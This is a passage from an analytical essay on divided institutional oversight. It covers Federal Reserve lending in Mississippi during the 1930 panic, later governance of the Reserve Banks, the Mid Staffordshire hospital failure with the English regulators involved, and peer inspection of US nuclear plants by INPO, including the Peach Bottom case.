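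Economists disagree about why so many banks failed in the 1930s. Some think that many of the banks were sound but ran out of cash when frightened depositors withdrew their money, so the Federal Reserve could have saved them with loans. Others think that the slump had already made the banks insolvent, so loans would have achieved little. National figures can't easily separate these explanations, because the Federal Reserve was reacting to the same events that were ruining the banks. Comparing banks across a Federal Reserve district border is usually difficult too, because most of these borders follow state lines and the banks on either side faced different state laws.

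Mississippi's roughly 310 banks faced the same state laws and the same examiners, who rotated statewide. About nine in ten held state charters, and most were small banks in cotton-growing counties. Few belonged to the Federal Reserve. They borrowed from larger city banks, which could borrow from the Reserve Bank, so the Reserve Bank's policy affected them indirectly.

Officials at the Atlanta Reserve Bank believed that a central bank should lend freely in a panic to banks that were solvent but short of cash. The Bank had rushed money to troubled areas in four panics since 1913. Officials at the St. Louis Reserve Bank believed that credit should shrink in a recession, because a smaller volume of business needed less of it. Their Bank discouraged borrowing by requiring $2 of a bank's most liquid assets as collateral for every $1 in cash. Neither Reserve Bank had designed its policy with Mississippi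 in mind, since the state was a small, outlying part of both districts.

The panic began in Nashville, where the financial conglomerate Caldwell and Company collapsed on 7 November 1930 and brought down banks in several states. In the next three weeks the Atlanta Reserve Bank increased its lending to member banks across its district by $2.8 million, while the St. Louis Reserve Bank's lending fell by $2.1 million. Mississippi's banks had no links to Caldwell, and conditions there stayed calm for six weeks. On 19 December state officials closed three of them, and the next day a larger bank voluntarily came under state control after the suspicious death of its president. Rumours spread from town to town, and 49 banks quickly closed.

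The table gives Richardson and Troost's failure rates. A bank counts as suspended if it closed to depositors for at least one business day, whether or not it later reopened, and as liquidated if it closed for good and a receiver took over.

| Year from 1 July | Suspended: Atlanta half | Suspended: St. Louis half | Liquidated: Atlanta half | Liquidated: St. Louis half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–30 | 7.1% | 3.0% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
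| 1930–31 (the panic) | 14.2% | 39.5% | 7.1% | 18.6% |
| 1931–32 | 14.9% | 11.8% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| 1932–33 | 7.5% | 7.9% | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| All four years, as a share of banks open in July 1929 | 38.7% | 59.2% | 26.8% | 34.4% |

In the year of the panic, banks in the St. Louis half suspended at nearly three times the rate of those in the Atlanta half. The other years make the comparison more convincing. Before the panic the Atlanta half was doing worse, partly because the main employers in two southern towns had closed. After St. Louis relaxed its collateral rules and began lending more in July 1931, the two halves had similar failure rates.

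The gap remained when Richardson and Troost looked only at banks within 50 miles of the border, or only at banks founded before the Federal Reserve, which could not have chosen their side of the border with it in mind. Using a statistical model that allowed for differences in the banks' finances and the local economy, they put the failure rate during the crisis at 1.74 per thousand banks per day, and estimated that it would have been 2.43 without Atlanta's intervention and 0.11 without the panic.

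Asset ratings also suggest that many of the closed banks were sound. Examiners had given good ratings to the assets of 55 per cent of the banks that suspended in the St. Louis half during the panic, compared with 25 per cent in the Atlanta half, though the Atlanta figure is based on only twelve banks. The number of wholesale firms also fell more in the St. Louis half between 1929 and 1933, by 34.7 per cent compared with 18.1 per cent in the Atlanta half.

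Richardson and Troost conclude that fewer banks would have failed in northern Mississippi, and the slump there would have been milder, if St. Louis had followed Atlanta's policy. They add that the Depression might have taken a different course if the other Reserve Banks had also followed it. Borrowers repaid Atlanta's emergency loans, and the Reserve Bank made a profit on them.

The study's main weakness is that it covers hundreds of banks but only one border and one panic. Bank runs are contagious, so a few unlucky rumours in the north could have closed many banks at once. Another cause would have had to strike the north in December 1930, stop at the district border and disappear by March. Richardson and Troost read seven newspapers from those months and found no report of one. Jalil's *Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics During the Great Depression* (2012) extended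 the comparison to counties along the border of the Atlanta district and estimated that Atlanta's policies reduced suspensions by 32 to 48 per cent. This makes bad luck in one state a less likely explanation, but the evidence still comes from a single, unusually active Reserve Bank.

The study can support either central control or regional independence in a two-tier system. Regional independence allowed St. Louis to let sound banks close, which a central body with the right policy could have prevented. But Richardson and Troost also report that much of the Federal Reserve's leadership thought emergency lending would make matters worse. If the Board had controlled lending everywhere in 1930, it might well have imposed St. Louis's policy on Atlanta. Independence protected the south of the state from a mistake common among the Federal Reserve's leaders, and it gave everyone else an example to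 learn from. Roosevelt noticed Atlanta's example and made Eugene Black, the head of the Atlanta bank, chairman of the Federal Reserve Board.

### The Banking Act of 1935

Congress chose central control in the Banking Act of 1935, which replaced the old Board with a Board of Governors. The president appoints its seven members to fourteen-year terms. The Treasury secretary and the supervisor of national banks lost their seats. A Federal Open Market Committee took over decisions on buying and selling government securities, which had become a more powerful tool than the discount rate. An earlier version of the committee, created in 1933, had let a Reserve Bank decline to take part, but the new law required every Reserve Bank to carry out the committee's decisions.

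The seven governors vote on the Federal Open Market Committee with five of the twelve Reserve Bank presidents, the banks' chief executives. The New York president always has a vote, and the others take turns. Institutions held a large majority of the seats on California's 1960 council, but the Reserve Bank presidents are a minority on the Federal Reserve's committee, so they can argue and dissent but cannot outvote a united Board.

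The Act also gave the Board control over who runs the Reserve Banks. Directors choose a president for a five-year term, but the Board must approve the choice. The Board can also remove a Reserve Bank's officers or directors if it states the cause in writing. It reviews the Reserve Banks' budgets and charges them for its own costs. The money comes mostly from interest on the securities the Reserve Banks hold, so neither tier depends on Congress for annual appropriations, unlike every asylum and university in the earlier cases.

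Reserve Bank directors still propose a discount rate at least every fourteen days, but it takes effect only if the Board approves. They also oversee the bank's management, budget and internal audit, and report on business in their district. Their most important remaining power is probably choosing the bank's president, who, unlike the directors, votes on interest rates for the whole country.

### Bankers on the board

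The Federal Reserve Board in Washington oversees each Reserve Bank. The Reserve Bank's staff examine commercial banks, including some that help to elect its directors. Bankers can tell a Reserve Bank a good deal about local lending, which was one reason to give them seats on its board in 1913. The objection is that a bank's chief executive may sit on the board of the organisation that examines his bank.

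The financial crisis of 2008 made this objection harder to ignore. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, published a review required by the Dodd-Frank Act. *GAO Raises Serious Concerns About Conflicts of Interest and Inadequate Transparency*, a summary by the watchdog group POGO, quotes the agency's warning of a "reputational risk" to the whole system from directors' ties to firms that the Federal Reserve supervised. Fox Business' *Regional Feds urged to avoid conflicts of interest* reports that many institutions linked to directors had used the emergency lending programmes. The auditors said that such ties can create the appearance of a conflict without causing an actual one.

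Some Reserve Banks already barred Class A directors from decisions about supervision staff or budgets. Most, however, had not written the directors' role in supervision into their bylaws, and most had no formal procedure for asking the Board to waive the conflict rules. GAO recommended that the Reserve Banks correct both omissions and disclose waivers where appropriate, but it did not propose taking away the member banks' votes.

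In *The Sanders Report on the GAO Audit on Major Conflicts of Interest* (2011), Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of the Federal Reserve, put the case against the arrangement more strongly. He counted 21 directors who had taken part in personnel decisions in the supervision departments. He also pointed to Stephen Friedman, who chaired the New York bank's board while also a director of Goldman Sachs. In late 2008 the Federal Reserve let Goldman become a bank holding company, which gave it access to cheap central bank loans.

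The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had already taken away the Class A directors' vote on appointing a Reserve Bank's president, leaving it to the Class B and Class C directors. This removed the most obvious conflict, in which bankers helped choose the head of their own supervisor. The remedy was limited because member banks still elect the Class B directors. It also would not have affected Friedman's vote, because the chair is always a Class C director.

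The change also left bankers on the boards. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, was a Class A director of the San Francisco Reserve Bank until his bank failed in March 2023. The Reserve Bank's examiners were responsible for supervising Silicon Valley Bank. The rules kept Becker out of supervisory decisions, and his position on the board is not evidence that he influenced any of them, but it meant that the public had to take the separation on trust.

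### Control of the Reserve Banks in 2025 and 2026

The Board's power to approve Reserve Bank presidents attracted little attention while reappointments were routine. That changed in 2025, when President Trump was demanding steep cuts in interest rates. His appointees on the Board were pressing for cuts, and the Reserve Bank presidents were more resistant. All twelve presidents' terms were due to end in February 2026, and a Board with a majority of Trump appointees could in principle have refused to reappoint them and so changed the votes of both tiers.

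Early that December, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that Reserve Bank presidents should have to live in their district for three years before taking office. Within days the Board unanimously reappointed eleven of the twelve, months earlier than usual. The twelfth, in Atlanta, had already announced that he was leaving. Ma (2025) reports in *The Fed just ‘Trump-proofed’ itself with a unanimous move* that investors took the reappointments as a sign that the central bank would keep its independence. Stephen Miran, a governor on leave from the White House, voted in favour. Before joining the administration he had argued that the president should be able to dismiss governors and Reserve Bank presidents at will, and that Congress should control the Federal Reserve's operating budget. "Trump-proofed" is too strong, because a later Board could still remove a Reserve Bank president. Who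 sits on the Board therefore matters to both tiers. Campbell (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows Cook to remain at Federal Reserve* that in June 2026 the Court let Governor Lisa Cook stay because Trump had not given her due process.

A quieter dispute concerns offices and staff. Governor Christopher Waller wants the twelve Reserve Banks to share functions such as human resources and information technology instead of each running its own. The Banks employ about 20,000 people in total, and their operating budgets rose by 16 per cent between 2014 and 2024. Waller says that economic research and contact with local businesses should stay in the districts, and that the Reserve Bank presidents will decide what to merge and where.

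The Spokesman-Review's *Waller’s push to shake up Fed stirs fears over regional autonomy* describes the suspicion this caused. Many staff first heard of the plan in a speech by a governor in Washington, who later said that it needed no vote by the Board or the presidents. Three days after that, the presidents sent their staff a rare joint message promising that modernisation would "strengthen our regional roots". Loretta Mester, a former president of the Cleveland bank, warned that the system's governance could change if Reserve Banks agreed to everything. *House Republicans rally around regional Fed banks* (Williams, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties made a similar case against merging the regional banks. The worry is reasonable, since New York's asylum superintendents had learned that whoever approves small purchases can end up deciding much else. But a shared payroll office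 need not affect a vote on interest rates, and some of the duplication is hard to defend.

Supervision of commercial banks is becoming more centralised. Officials in Washington set the policy for examining banks, and the twelve Reserve Banks carry it out. In October 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Board's vice chair for supervision, announced that five regional leaders would take charge of this work. In The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*, she blames the present structure for separating responsibility from accountability, and says that its many committees became "a source for plausible deniability". She is repeating an old complaint about divided oversight, that each tier can blame the other after a failure. She was defending a plan that would give her own office more control, but an independent review she had commissioned of Silicon Valley Bank's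 collapse also found that examiners were slow to act.

Examiners will stay in their current offices and keep supervising the same banks. The five regions will follow state lines instead of the 1913 district borders, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026), a law firm's account of the speech. Mississippi will then have one head of supervision, although the Atlanta and St. Louis Reserve Banks will each still lend to banks in their own half of the state.

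## English hospitals: national regulators and foundation trust boards

Unlike the Federal Reserve, which has one central body, England's public hospitals had several, each checking something different. For a few years in the 2000s, most of them were monitoring the same failing hospital. The National Health Service (NHS) pays for hospital care out of taxes. Until 2004, the health secretary could give orders to any NHS trust, a public body that runs one or more hospitals. A 2003 act let trusts apply to become foundation trusts, which ministers could not direct, and the first ten started in April 2004. A foundation trust could keep its surpluses, borrow within limits and decide for itself what to build.

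Each foundation trust had a board of directors and a council of governors. Local residents, patients and staff could sign up as members, who elected most of the governors. The governors appointed and could dismiss the chair and the other non-executive directors, who held no management job at the trust. The non-executives chose the chief executive, subject to the governors' approval. The governors were unpaid and mostly local, like the trustees that the Massachusetts committee had wanted for its asylums in 1859, but they did not manage the trust.

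### What each national body checked

The Department of Health set policy for every trust, including a target that almost all emergency patients wait no more than four hours. It also set standards of care and, increasingly, prices. Under the national tariff, hospitals received a fixed payment for each type of treatment, adjusted for local costs.

Monitor, the regulator for foundation trusts, was independent of ministers and accountable to Parliament. It decided which applicants to authorise and could later remove their directors. In a note on its role, Monitor described its job as ensuring that foundation trusts were "well-managed and financially viable" so that they could deliver good care. Its assessors knew much more about finance than about medicine.

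The Healthcare Commission inspected quality at all trusts, published an annual rating of each and could investigate serious failures. The strategic health authority, the Department's regional arm, managed the performance of ordinary trusts and decided whether to support their applications for foundation status. It lost its authority over a trust once Monitor had authorised that trust as a foundation trust. Local bodies called primary care trusts bought care from hospitals and were supposed to monitor it.

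So money, quality and performance each had an inspector. A trust's board was still responsible for all of them.

### How Mid Staffordshire became a foundation trust

The Mid Staffordshire trust ran hospitals in Stafford and Cannock. In 2004 national inspectors cut its rating from three stars, the highest, to none. A new chair and chief executive set out to restore its reputation, and foundation status would show that they had succeeded. The government was also pressing trusts to prepare to apply for it.

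An applicant for foundation trust status had to show that its finances were sound. In 2006–07 Mid Staffordshire set out to save £10 million, about 8 per cent of its turnover, and cut more than 150 ward and office posts, although its wards already had too few nurses. *All Mid Staffs Inquiry*, the health-service magazine HSJ's collection of reports on the later hearings, mentions the trust's 2008 request for £1.35 million to employ more nurses. The trust was forecasting a surplus of £1.6 million at the time.

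In April 2007 Dr Foster, a company that compared hospitals, published a mortality ratio of 127 for the trust, on a scale where 100 is the national average. The trust's rate for emergency patients had been high for several years, but nobody there had investigated it. Managers then set up a group, which spent much of its effort on clinical coding, the way hospital staff record each patient's illnesses. Coding was worth checking, because a hospital that under-records how ill its patients are will appear to have too many deaths. But neglect on the wards could produce the same ratio, and correcting the codes could not rule that out.

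Brian Jarman, the Imperial College professor who devised the ratio, writes in The Lancet (2013) that the application received approval to go to Monitor in June 2007, two months after Dr Foster published its figure. He adds that the trust told Monitor the high ratio was an artefact of coding. The trust's staff had logged on and viewed its mortality alerts 847 times. Jarman was defending his own method, but others had reasons to doubt it. The regional authority commissioned the University of Birmingham to study the method's weaknesses. Digital Health's *Indicators and placards* (2013) reports that a rival company, CHKS, found that the trust was not an outlier on CHKS's own index.

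Patients' families and some of the staff had better information than the statisticians. Relatives complained about patients left unwashed, thirsty or without pain relief. The directors mostly saw complaints as totals and categories, so they learned little about what had happened. Helene Donnelly, an emergency nurse, spoke out in October 2007. HSJ reports that the trust ignored some of the staff who raised concerns, and that others faced threats. Around the same time, Julie Bailey, whose mother had died at Stafford Hospital, started a campaign group with other bereaved families.

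Monitor's *Update on progress following internal audit report of Sep 2009* (2010) dates the authorisation to 1 February 2008 and the start of the Healthcare Commission's investigation to March 2008. Monitor declared the trust well run while the Commission was preparing to investigate whether it was safe.

### The investigation of 2009

The Healthcare Commission had been receiving statistical alerts about the trust since the summer of 2007. When the trust's explanations did not satisfy its analysts, it sent investigators, who interviewed patients and staff and observed the wards. They found receptionists with no clinical training deciding which emergency patients looked urgent. Nurses had switched off heart monitors because nobody had taught them to use the equipment. Doctors left seriously ill patients to treat minor cases that were about to exceed the four-hour limit.

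The trust's chair and chief executive left shortly before the commission published its report on 18 March 2009. With both posts empty, Monitor found the trust in significant breach of two conditions of its authorisation and intervened before the report was published. Monitor had held the power to replace the trust's leaders since authorising the trust, but used it only at the end of another body's year-long investigation. In 2013 Monitor put the trust into special administration, a form of insolvency for public hospitals, and neighbouring trusts took over both sites the next year.

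### How many people died

The evidence does not establish that up to 1,200 patients died unnecessarily at Stafford, although newspapers have often reported this. To calculate a hospital's mortality ratio, analysts estimate how many of its patients would have died if people of the same age, with the same recorded illnesses, had died at the national rate. A ratio of 127 means that 127 patients died for every 100 expected deaths. The 27 extra deaths are called "excess" deaths, and they may reflect bad care, inaccurate coding of illnesses, chance and anything else the estimate leaves out.

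Robert Francis, the barrister who led two inquiries into the trust, published figures of 492 excess deaths between 2005 and 2008, and 1,197 between 1996 and 2008. HSJ calls these the "actual" number of excess deaths, which overstates their certainty. *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, points out that Jarman himself supplied the numbers and objected to the term. A high ratio does not prove that anyone died needlessly, and the only way to judge a particular death is to read the patient's notes. The figures also cover all deaths at the trust, although only emergency patients had the raised death rate.

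A leaked estimate added to the confusion. The Healthcare Commission had removed from its report, before publication, an estimate of 400 to 1,200 excess deaths over about three years, whereas Francis's figure of 1,197 covered twelve. *Rigging the death rate*, in the London Review of Books, notes that it is unclear how newspapers got from the statistics to a count of unnecessary deaths.

Investigators had direct evidence of poor care, so uncertainty about the total does not excuse the hospital. In his first report, in 2010, Francis wanted hospitals to treat the ratios as "a prompt to examine particular areas of patient care" (quoted in Digital Health, *Mid Staffs report demands stats overhaul*, 2010). In 2007 the trust and the regional authority had instead spent their time arguing about whether the number was right.

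### How each body took assurance from another

Families wanted to know why so many organisations had missed the problem. In June 2010 the government announced a public inquiry under Francis to examine the bodies that bought, supervised and regulated the trust's care (UK government, *Government response to the Francis report*, 2013). The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) produced three volumes and 290 recommendations. The table shows the main links in the chain of oversight it described.

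| Body | What it was responsible for | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Trust board | Everything at the trust | Managers' reports on finance and targets |
| Primary care trust | Buying care and monitoring it | The Healthcare Commission's ratings |
| Strategic health authority | Performance, and support for the application | The ratings, and the trust's account of its mortality figures |
| Department of Health | Letting the application go to Monitor | The strategic health authority's support |
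| Monitor | Authorising the trust | The Department's approval, and the ratings for quality |
| Healthcare Commission | Rating quality | The trust's declaration that it met the standards, checked against data and some inspections |

Monitor relied on the commission's rating, which started from the applicant trust's own declaration, so Monitor was partly relying on the trust's word without realising it. The five approvals were less independent than they looked, and hardly anyone had visited a ward. Monitor and the commission were also examining the trust in the same months of 2007 without properly sharing what they knew.

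The trust's directors were also reassured by the regulators. HSJ reported that one former director, whose board had been responsible for the hospital, told the inquiry of his "amazement" that Monitor had not noticed the hospital's problems during the authorisation process.

Francis described a system in which people assumed that monitoring and intervention were "the responsibility of someone else". An old objection to divided oversight is that each tier will think the other is watching, and his inquiry found evidence of this in documents and witness testimony. He still put the primary blame on the trust's board, whose members could have visited the emergency department themselves.

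This evidence has two limits. Most of the bad care took place before February 2008, while Mid Staffordshire was still an ordinary trust under the regional authority, so the freedoms of a foundation trust can't have caused it, although the pursuit of those freedoms probably made it worse. Also, an inquiry into one disaster can't show how often the same chain of assurance worked well elsewhere. David Nicholson, who had briefly run the regional authority and later ran the whole NHS, thought the case was "singular". Jarman reports that the inquiry's own counsel called that attitude very dangerous and said the evidence did not support it.

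### Does competition make hospitals less safe?

English hospitals belong to the state, but since 1991 governments have encouraged them to compete for patients. Governments have done this in two ways, so economists have been able to compare the results.

In the internal market of the 1990s, public purchasers bargained with hospitals over price and knew very little about quality. In *Competition and Quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) studied deaths after heart attacks from 1991 to 1999, measuring competition by the number of hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. They relied on changes in policy because cities differ from the countryside in many ways, and a simple comparison of hospitals with many and few rivals would prove little. Ministers promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it. If competition affected death rates, the difference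 in those rates between the two groups of hospitals should have changed as the policy did.

Propper and colleagues found that competition between hospitals was associated with more deaths. In the published version of their study, they also linked it to shorter waiting times, and concluded that hospitals had let quality slip where purchasers could not see it in order to improve waiting times, which purchasers could see. An earlier paper, *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2004), used average death rates for 1995 to 1998 and also found a harmful effect, though a small one.

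The second experiment began in 2006, when patients who needed planned treatment could choose their hospital and the tariff fixed the hospital's payment. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, who had also led the earlier research, compared 162 hospitals before and after the change. They measured each local market's concentration with an index that falls as patients are spread more evenly among more hospitals. Where the index was 10 per cent lower, the death rate within 30 days of a heart attack fell by about 2.9 per cent, equivalent to a drop from 10 deaths per 100 patients to about 9.7. Patients also went home sooner, and spending did not rise. Zack Cooper and colleagues, in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), used a similar before-and-after design and also found that heart-attack deaths fell faster in more competitive areas.

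Economic theory offers an explanation for the reversal. A hospital that can bargain over price may win contracts by cutting costs in ways the buyer can't see. If a central body fixes the price above the cost of treating one more patient, the hospital can attract patients only by offering better or quicker care. However, patients in 2006 also had more information about hospitals than purchasers had in 1991, so the studies don't show that prices account for the whole difference.

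Allyson Pollock and colleagues criticized the later studies in The Lancet in 2011. They argued that people having heart attacks do not choose a hospital, so it was unclear how a policy about choice for planned operations could have saved them. They also suggested that other improvements in heart treatment might have reached competitive areas first. The economists replied that they had used heart-attack deaths because these patients do not choose. If patients could choose, a good hospital might attract the sickest ones and look worse. The economists took heart-attack deaths as a sign of how well the whole hospital was run.

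Some later evidence supports that reply. Nicholas Bloom, Carol Propper and colleagues (2015) noticed that governments avoid closing hospitals in marginal constituencies, which leaves some areas with more hospitals for reasons unrelated to quality. They found that hospitals with more rivals had better management and better heart-attack survival. Other evidence goes against it. Giuseppe Moscelli, Hugh Gravelle and Luigi Siciliani (2021) studied patients who had a real choice of hospital and found that the 2006 reforms lowered quality for hip and knee replacements but not for heart bypass operations. They suspected that hospitals were losing more money on hip and knee replacements. This fits the theory fairly well, because a hospital has no reason to attract patients if the price is below the cost of treating them.

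The studies therefore do not support a general claim that competition makes institutions safer or more dangerous. The effect seems to depend on what the central body sets and what the buyer can see. The studies also measure averages, so heart-attack care could improve across 162 hospitals while one of them, in Stafford, was failing its patients.

### What changed after the inquiry

The Healthcare Commission closed two weeks after publishing its report on Mid Staffordshire. Ministers had already decided to merge it with two other inspectorates into the Care Quality Commission. Monitor asked its auditors, KPMG, to review Monitor's part in the failure and accepted all 14 recommendations. The main one was to share information with other bodies. Monitor also began to examine how a trust's board kept track of quality.

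Larger reforms followed in 2013 and 2014. The Care Quality Commission appointed a chief inspector of hospitals, who sent in large teams that included doctors, nurses and patients. New rules required trusts to tell patients when care had harmed them, and required directors to pass a "fit and proper person" test. The government also ordered a review of 14 other trusts with persistently high death rates and put 11 of them into special measures, so Mid Staffordshire's problems were probably not unique.

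In March 2014 the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told the Commons that the Care Quality Commission, "once ridiculed, is now trusted", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Francis Report* (2014). But ten years later one of his successors, Wes Streeting, called the commission unfit for purpose after a review found that it was carrying out far too few inspections.

Meanwhile the government reorganised the national bodies again. A 2012 act abolished the strategic health authorities and primary care trusts and created NHS England, a national body at arm's length from ministers, to run the health service's budget. Monitor became part of a larger regulator in 2016, and NHS England formally absorbed that regulator in 2022. This left fewer bodies that could each assume another was watching the hospitals. But NHS England, which planned and paid for hospital care, now also judged the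 hospitals' boards, an arrangement Craig and colleagues had objected to in the 1890s.

### Abolishing NHS England and the councils of governors

The government announced in March 2025 that it would abolish NHS England, and on 14 May 2026 it introduced a Health Bill to do so (Carnall Farrar, *The 2026 Health Bill*, 2026). The bill would move most of NHS England's powers to the health secretary and the Department of Health and Social Care. According to *Explaining the Health Bill (NHS Modernisation Bill 2026)*, a guide by the King's Fund, a health think tank, the government argues that too many bodies have overlapping duties and that local services have to answer to "two centres". The Mid Staffordshire case supports the argument for fewer centres.

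The bill would also end the requirement for foundation trusts to have councils of governors. The health secretary would take over the governors' power to appoint chairs and non-executive directors. DHSC argues in *Health Bill* (2026), a fact sheet on hospital trusts, that governors partly duplicate national oversight and that trusts could find more flexible ways to listen to local people. In a committee debate transcribed in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 29*, the minister Karin Smyth connected the change with making patients' experience central to hospitals' decisions.

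Hospital leaders are less sure. NHS Providers, the trusts' membership body, says in its *Parliamentary briefing* that ministerial appointments would compromise the independence that the government praises in foundation trusts. It also proposes a separate regulatory unit inside the department, so that the minister is not "marking his own homework". Lawyers at DAC Beachcroft note that the power to remove chairs and non-executives would also pass to the health secretary.

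These criticisms seem right that power would shift to the minister, who sets policy and would also choose a trust's non-executive directors, license the trust and judge its performance. The trust's board would resemble a subsidiary's board more than the independent boards of 2004. Governors may have been weak, but they were the only people outside the national government who could dismiss a foundation trust's chair. Few governors could have prevented the failure at Stafford, where the council was formed only after Monitor's approval.

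The government has promised the best-performing trusts more control over their affairs through a new "advanced" foundation status, and it expects every trust to adopt the foundation model by 2035. Another clause would let the health secretary turn a failing foundation trust back into an ordinary one. Parliament created a similar power in 2009, after Mid Staffordshire, and repealed it in 2012. The new power would make a mistaken approval easier to reverse, but boards will again badly want the higher status, and assessors will need to ask what an applicant has cut to get it.

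By mid-November 2026 the bill had passed the Commons and was in the House of Lords, and it still included the abolition of NHS England, according to *Health Bill 2026* (2026), an update by the law firm Weightmans. Governors keep their powers until the bill becomes law. Ministers have dropped their plan to merge the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates the causes of accidents, into the Care Quality Commission. DHSC announced in October that the investigations body would keep its present legal status, so an investigator separate from the inspectorate will still be able to examine cases that the inspectors missed.

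## Nuclear power plants: the regulator, the industry institute and utility boards

The government created all the national bodies that oversaw English hospitals. American nuclear power plants also have a government regulator, but since 1979 they have had a second central body as well, an institute that their owners set up, pay for and run. California tried something similar in 1960, when its universities took most of the seats on the council meant to coordinate them, but that council could only advise. The nuclear institute has no legal powers either, but in 1988 it helped to force out the leaders of a large electricity company.

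In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The president's commission on the accident wanted the regulator to set strict standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, continued to set legal requirements and could fine a company or close its plant. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Each utility's board remained responsible for its own plants and for the executives who ran them.

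### How INPO works

INPO relies on inspections by people who run other reactors. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, described how the inspections worked at the time. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing and reviewing its findings. Inspectors watched crews handle simulated emergencies and looked at how managers dealt with mistakes. INPO discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists.

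INPO then graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. At a private meeting each year, its president showed the utilities' chief executives the grade of every site. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. About 40 per cent of plants had a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or a 4.

The public does not see the grades. INPO shares useful lessons with other plants on a private website, without naming the plant they came from. It meets with the NRC four times a year and notifies the agency of serious problems at particular plants. Confidentiality makes it easier for a plant's staff to admit mistakes to inspectors from another company, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO grades too generously.

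Insurance adds to the peer pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, covers damage to the plants and charges less for those with good INPO grades. A utility that leaves INPO has to show the insurer that it can arrange equally good oversight. No utility had tried this by 2011.

INPO's directors are mostly utility chief executives, so the people whose plants it grades also approve its budget, which was $99 million in 2010. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has asked whether an industry-funded inspector can be impartial. Industry funding does help INPO hire experts, because it can match utility salaries and a government agency usually can't. In January 2026 INPO had 300 staff and about 60 people on loan (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

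### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and owned it jointly with three other utilities. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut down both of the plant's working reactors because operators had been sleeping on duty. By then INPO had been warning the company about the plant for more than two years.

INPO's president, Zack Pate, later set out the history in a letter to a committee of the company's directors, and the company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988). The table follows Pate's chronology and adds a fine that the NRC imposed in 1986.

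| Date | What happened | Who heard about it |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO found that performance was declining | Chief executive and chief operating officer |
| December 1985 | INPO gave the plant a 5 | The same two executives |
| June 1986 | The NRC fined the company $200,000 for operators' errors | Chairman and chief executive, by letter |
| October 1986 | INPO raised the grade to 4 | The company's managers |
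| 31 March 1987 | The NRC ordered the shutdown | The public |
| 28 August 1987 | Pate gave his opinion of the company's recovery plan | The board's nuclear oversight committee |
| September 1987 | INPO gave the plant a 5 again | Chief executive |
| 11 January 1988 | Pate wrote to the committee | Every director, at Pate's request |

James Everett was both chief executive and chairman of the board. For more than two years, while INPO was criticising his management, he was therefore well placed to decide how much the other directors heard about the criticism. Pate listed no meeting with them before August 1987, five months after the shutdown.

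INPO had identified the problem early. After the 1984 inspection it told the company that supervisors were unwilling to confront bad work, and that the plant's managers expected their superiors to overrule them if they enforced higher standards. The next inspection found many of the same faults, and Pate thought the executives were defensive when he raised them.

The NRC learned about the sleeping from six General Electric engineers, not from INPO. The company had hired the engineers in late 1986 to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. They told the company's managers what they were seeing, and when nothing improved they told the NRC. The oil spill commission gives INPO more of the credit, saying that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. Pate had every reason to agree, but he credited the engineers. The commission also says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown,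 but Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after receiving one.

INPO gained influence once the plant was closed. Everett asked it to form an industry panel to advise on the recovery, but in August 1987 the company sent the NRC a plan without properly consulting the panel. The directors' committee then asked Pate for his view. He said the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but the company's basic approach to running reactors had not changed and any improvement probably wouldn't last.

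Over the next four months INPO collected more evidence. In October Everett asked INPO's inspectors, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised the company. In December the company refused to show INPO the records of its interviews with staff about the sleeping, then relented. INPO's reviewer found a stack of paper about seven inches thick, but no written analysis. At least one person had described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Staff had also mentioned video games and rubber-band fights.

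In a letter of January 1988, Pate put the main blame on the company's headquarters. He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, while nobody in the corporate organisation appeared to have faced any consequences. He doubted that the same managers would achieve much in new posts. He also asked the company to give copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the head of the NRC. INPO could not dismiss anyone, but the directors would find it harder to do nothing if their insurer, partners and regulator all knew what Pate had told them.

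Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned on 3 February, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records that in March the company named a new president and a new head of nuclear operations, and announced that Everett would retire. That summer the NRC fined the company $1.25 million, its largest fine up to then, and the company chose not to contest it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) also proposed action against the individual operators. The NRC approved a new restart plan that October and was still inspecting the plant the following spring.

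Rees conducted more than a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the fullest account of INPO's rise. He calls the system "communitarian regulation", in which companies hold one another to a standard because each depends on the others' good conduct. In the oil spill commission's retelling, the industry learned from Peach Bottom that "INPO has a great deal of clout".

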